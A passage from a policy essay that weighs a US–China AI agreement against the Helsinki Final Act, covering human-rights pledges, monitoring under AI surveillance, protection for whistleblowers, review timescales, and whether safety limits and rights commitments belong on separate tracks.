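Washington does seem indifferent. Trump told his audience in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", although he also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *APEC Summit* (2026) that Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration after their own meeting in Shenzhen, saying that the International Criminal Court must respect the limits of its authority. If that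 is accurate, the American government was more willing to join China and Russia in restraining an international court than to question how they treat their citizens.

Other governments could raise rights in their own talks with China. Australia agreed in November to set up an AI dialogue with Beijing, but 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* describes its subjects as safety, governance and applications. According to the Chinese side's account of the meeting, Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said that differences must not disrupt the relationship, though he may have been firmer in private than that account suggests. A middle-sized country that questions China alone risks the kind of retaliation Norway faced over Liu Xiaobo's Nobel Prize.

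European governments would do better if they negotiated together and had a veto. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, so in practice an access agreement would need European consent. They could withhold that consent until the text included human-rights commitments. But they would have to resist pressure from the US government and from their own exporters, and they gave way to the Americans quite easily in the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention.

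Congress could also take up human rights. The Republicans lost the midterm elections in November, and in 1976 Congress created the monitoring commission that Millicent Fenwick had proposed, despite the State Department's objections. A similar body for AI could collect evidence on surveillance even if the president never mentioned the subject to Xi. But Congress also passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, and if it attached a condition to an AI agreement after negotiations had ended, China might refuse to sign.

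### Monitoring under AI surveillance

The Moscow Helsinki Group worked for about nine months before the first arrests, and it would have less time now. In a city with face recognition and real-name train tickets, the police could find out about a journey like Alexeyeva's to Vilnius before she arrived. Software can also search millions of messages to identify people whom KGB officers would have had to find themselves.

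Requiring governments to print the agreement in state newspapers would help a little. Censors would then have difficulty deleting every quotation from it, though they have done this with parts of China's constitution.

Outside monitors can do some of the work that citizens did in the 1970s. Police forces have to buy surveillance systems, and companies advertise them. In 2020 the American research firm IPVM found a test report on Huawei's website about face-recognition software that could send police a "Uyghur alarm". Exiles, former employees and foreign customers of Chinese surveillance companies can provide more evidence. Such evidence is better for showing what a system can do than what happened to a particular person, and governments can hide their purchases once they know who is reading their purchase notices.

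Reports from inside AI companies would be the most valuable kind, but also the most dangerous to make. A Chinese court is unlikely to protect an engineer who tells foreigners about a secret project, because prosecutors could call the project a state secret. American companies and agencies have secrets to protect as well. The agreement could give inspectors the right to interview staff in private, and the other signatories could promise visas to people who had reported a breach and to their families. If inspectors interviewed everyone on a list, the police would find it harder to guess who had talked. These measures would not make reporting safe in an authoritarian state, but they would give staff some protection that doesn't depend only on that state's goodwill.

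### A slow review for a fast technology

Lasting political change came more than a decade after the Final Act, and the Madrid review alone took nearly three years. An AI agreement that needed a meeting like Madrid's to revise a technical limit would be too slow to be useful. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the Hong Kong forum that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

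The parts of the package can operate on different timescales. The Stockholm rules took years to negotiate but required states to answer inspection requests within a day. Under an AI agreement, technical staff could exchange incident notices within hours and adjust the thresholds every few months within a range ministers had approved. The yearly meeting could deal with rights and any disputes the staff had failed to settle.

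A slow procedure may harm rights more than safety. A police force can install a surveillance system in a year and will not want to remove it. By the time a review meeting reached agreement, citizens who might have invoked their government's promise could be in prison or too frightened to try. Governments could be asked to publish their plans before installing such systems, much as the Final Act asked them to announce military exercises in advance. This would allow earlier objections but would not stop a government determined to go ahead.

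The rapid turnover of AI chips could give suppliers more frequent leverage than the West had after 1975, when it had to wait for Moscow to want something new. AI chips lose their value quickly, so a country that depends on imported ones will soon want the next generation. Each new request would give suppliers another chance to ask about earlier promises. Suppliers would have this leverage over China only as long as its own chips remained clearly worse.

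### Rights disputes and the safety limits

Suppose China arrests a well-known engineer a year after signing, and several parliaments demand a response. If everything is in one treaty, the obvious response is to suspend some of it. Beijing might then stop admitting inspectors, and both sides would lose the safety limits over a case unrelated to dangerous AI. Europe could tolerate the eight-month break in the Madrid meeting over martial law in Poland, but states that depend on daily incident notices could not safely go that long without them.

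Putting the safety and rights commitments on separate tracks would reduce this danger. The safety and access commitments would go in a treaty with its own inspectors, and a state could suspend them only in response to a breach of that treaty. The rights pledges would go in a politically binding declaration that the leaders signed at the same ceremony. Cyrus Vance similarly kept human rights and arms control apart during the dissident trials of 1978. One drawback is that the US Senate would have to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority. To move faster, a government might make the whole package politically binding first and turn the safety part into a treaty later.

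Critics from the rights side will say that this removes the linkage. If China keeps its access to chips after arresting the engineer, it has no reason to keep the second promise. In the invented example, a Chinese government that kept its access and dropped the rights pledges would go from 3 points to 11. It could do so without withdrawing, by ignoring the declaration as Moscow largely did until the mid-1980s.

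But tying existing access to conduct on rights would recreate Jackson–Vanik, which Moscow refused. Foreign officials could cut off chips that China depended on whenever they disliked a verdict, so Beijing would either stay out or hurry to replace the chips. At Vienna, Western governments left the Stockholm agreement alone and linked only new talks to human rights. Suppliers could likewise maintain China's existing licences as long as it respects the safety limits, and link only the next generation of chips to the rights review.

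Linkage could also give states more to lose by leaving the whole agreement. A state that withdrew would lose access, shared research and the incident notices, and other governments would draw conclusions from its departure. Russia stopped sharing military data in 2023 but stayed in the OSCE, dropping a commitment that constrained it while keeping the membership it valued. A common exit clause for safety and access would make it harder for a state to do the same under an AI agreement.

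However, the rights pledges could also give a government an excuse to escape the safety limits. It could say it was leaving because of interference in its internal affairs, and some other states would sympathise. If the pledges were in a separate document, the government would have to withdraw from the safety treaty openly and give a reason related to safety. Lonergan observes that a departure from expected behaviour can serve as an early warning. That warning is easier to interpret when a government cannot blame a dispute over a dissident.
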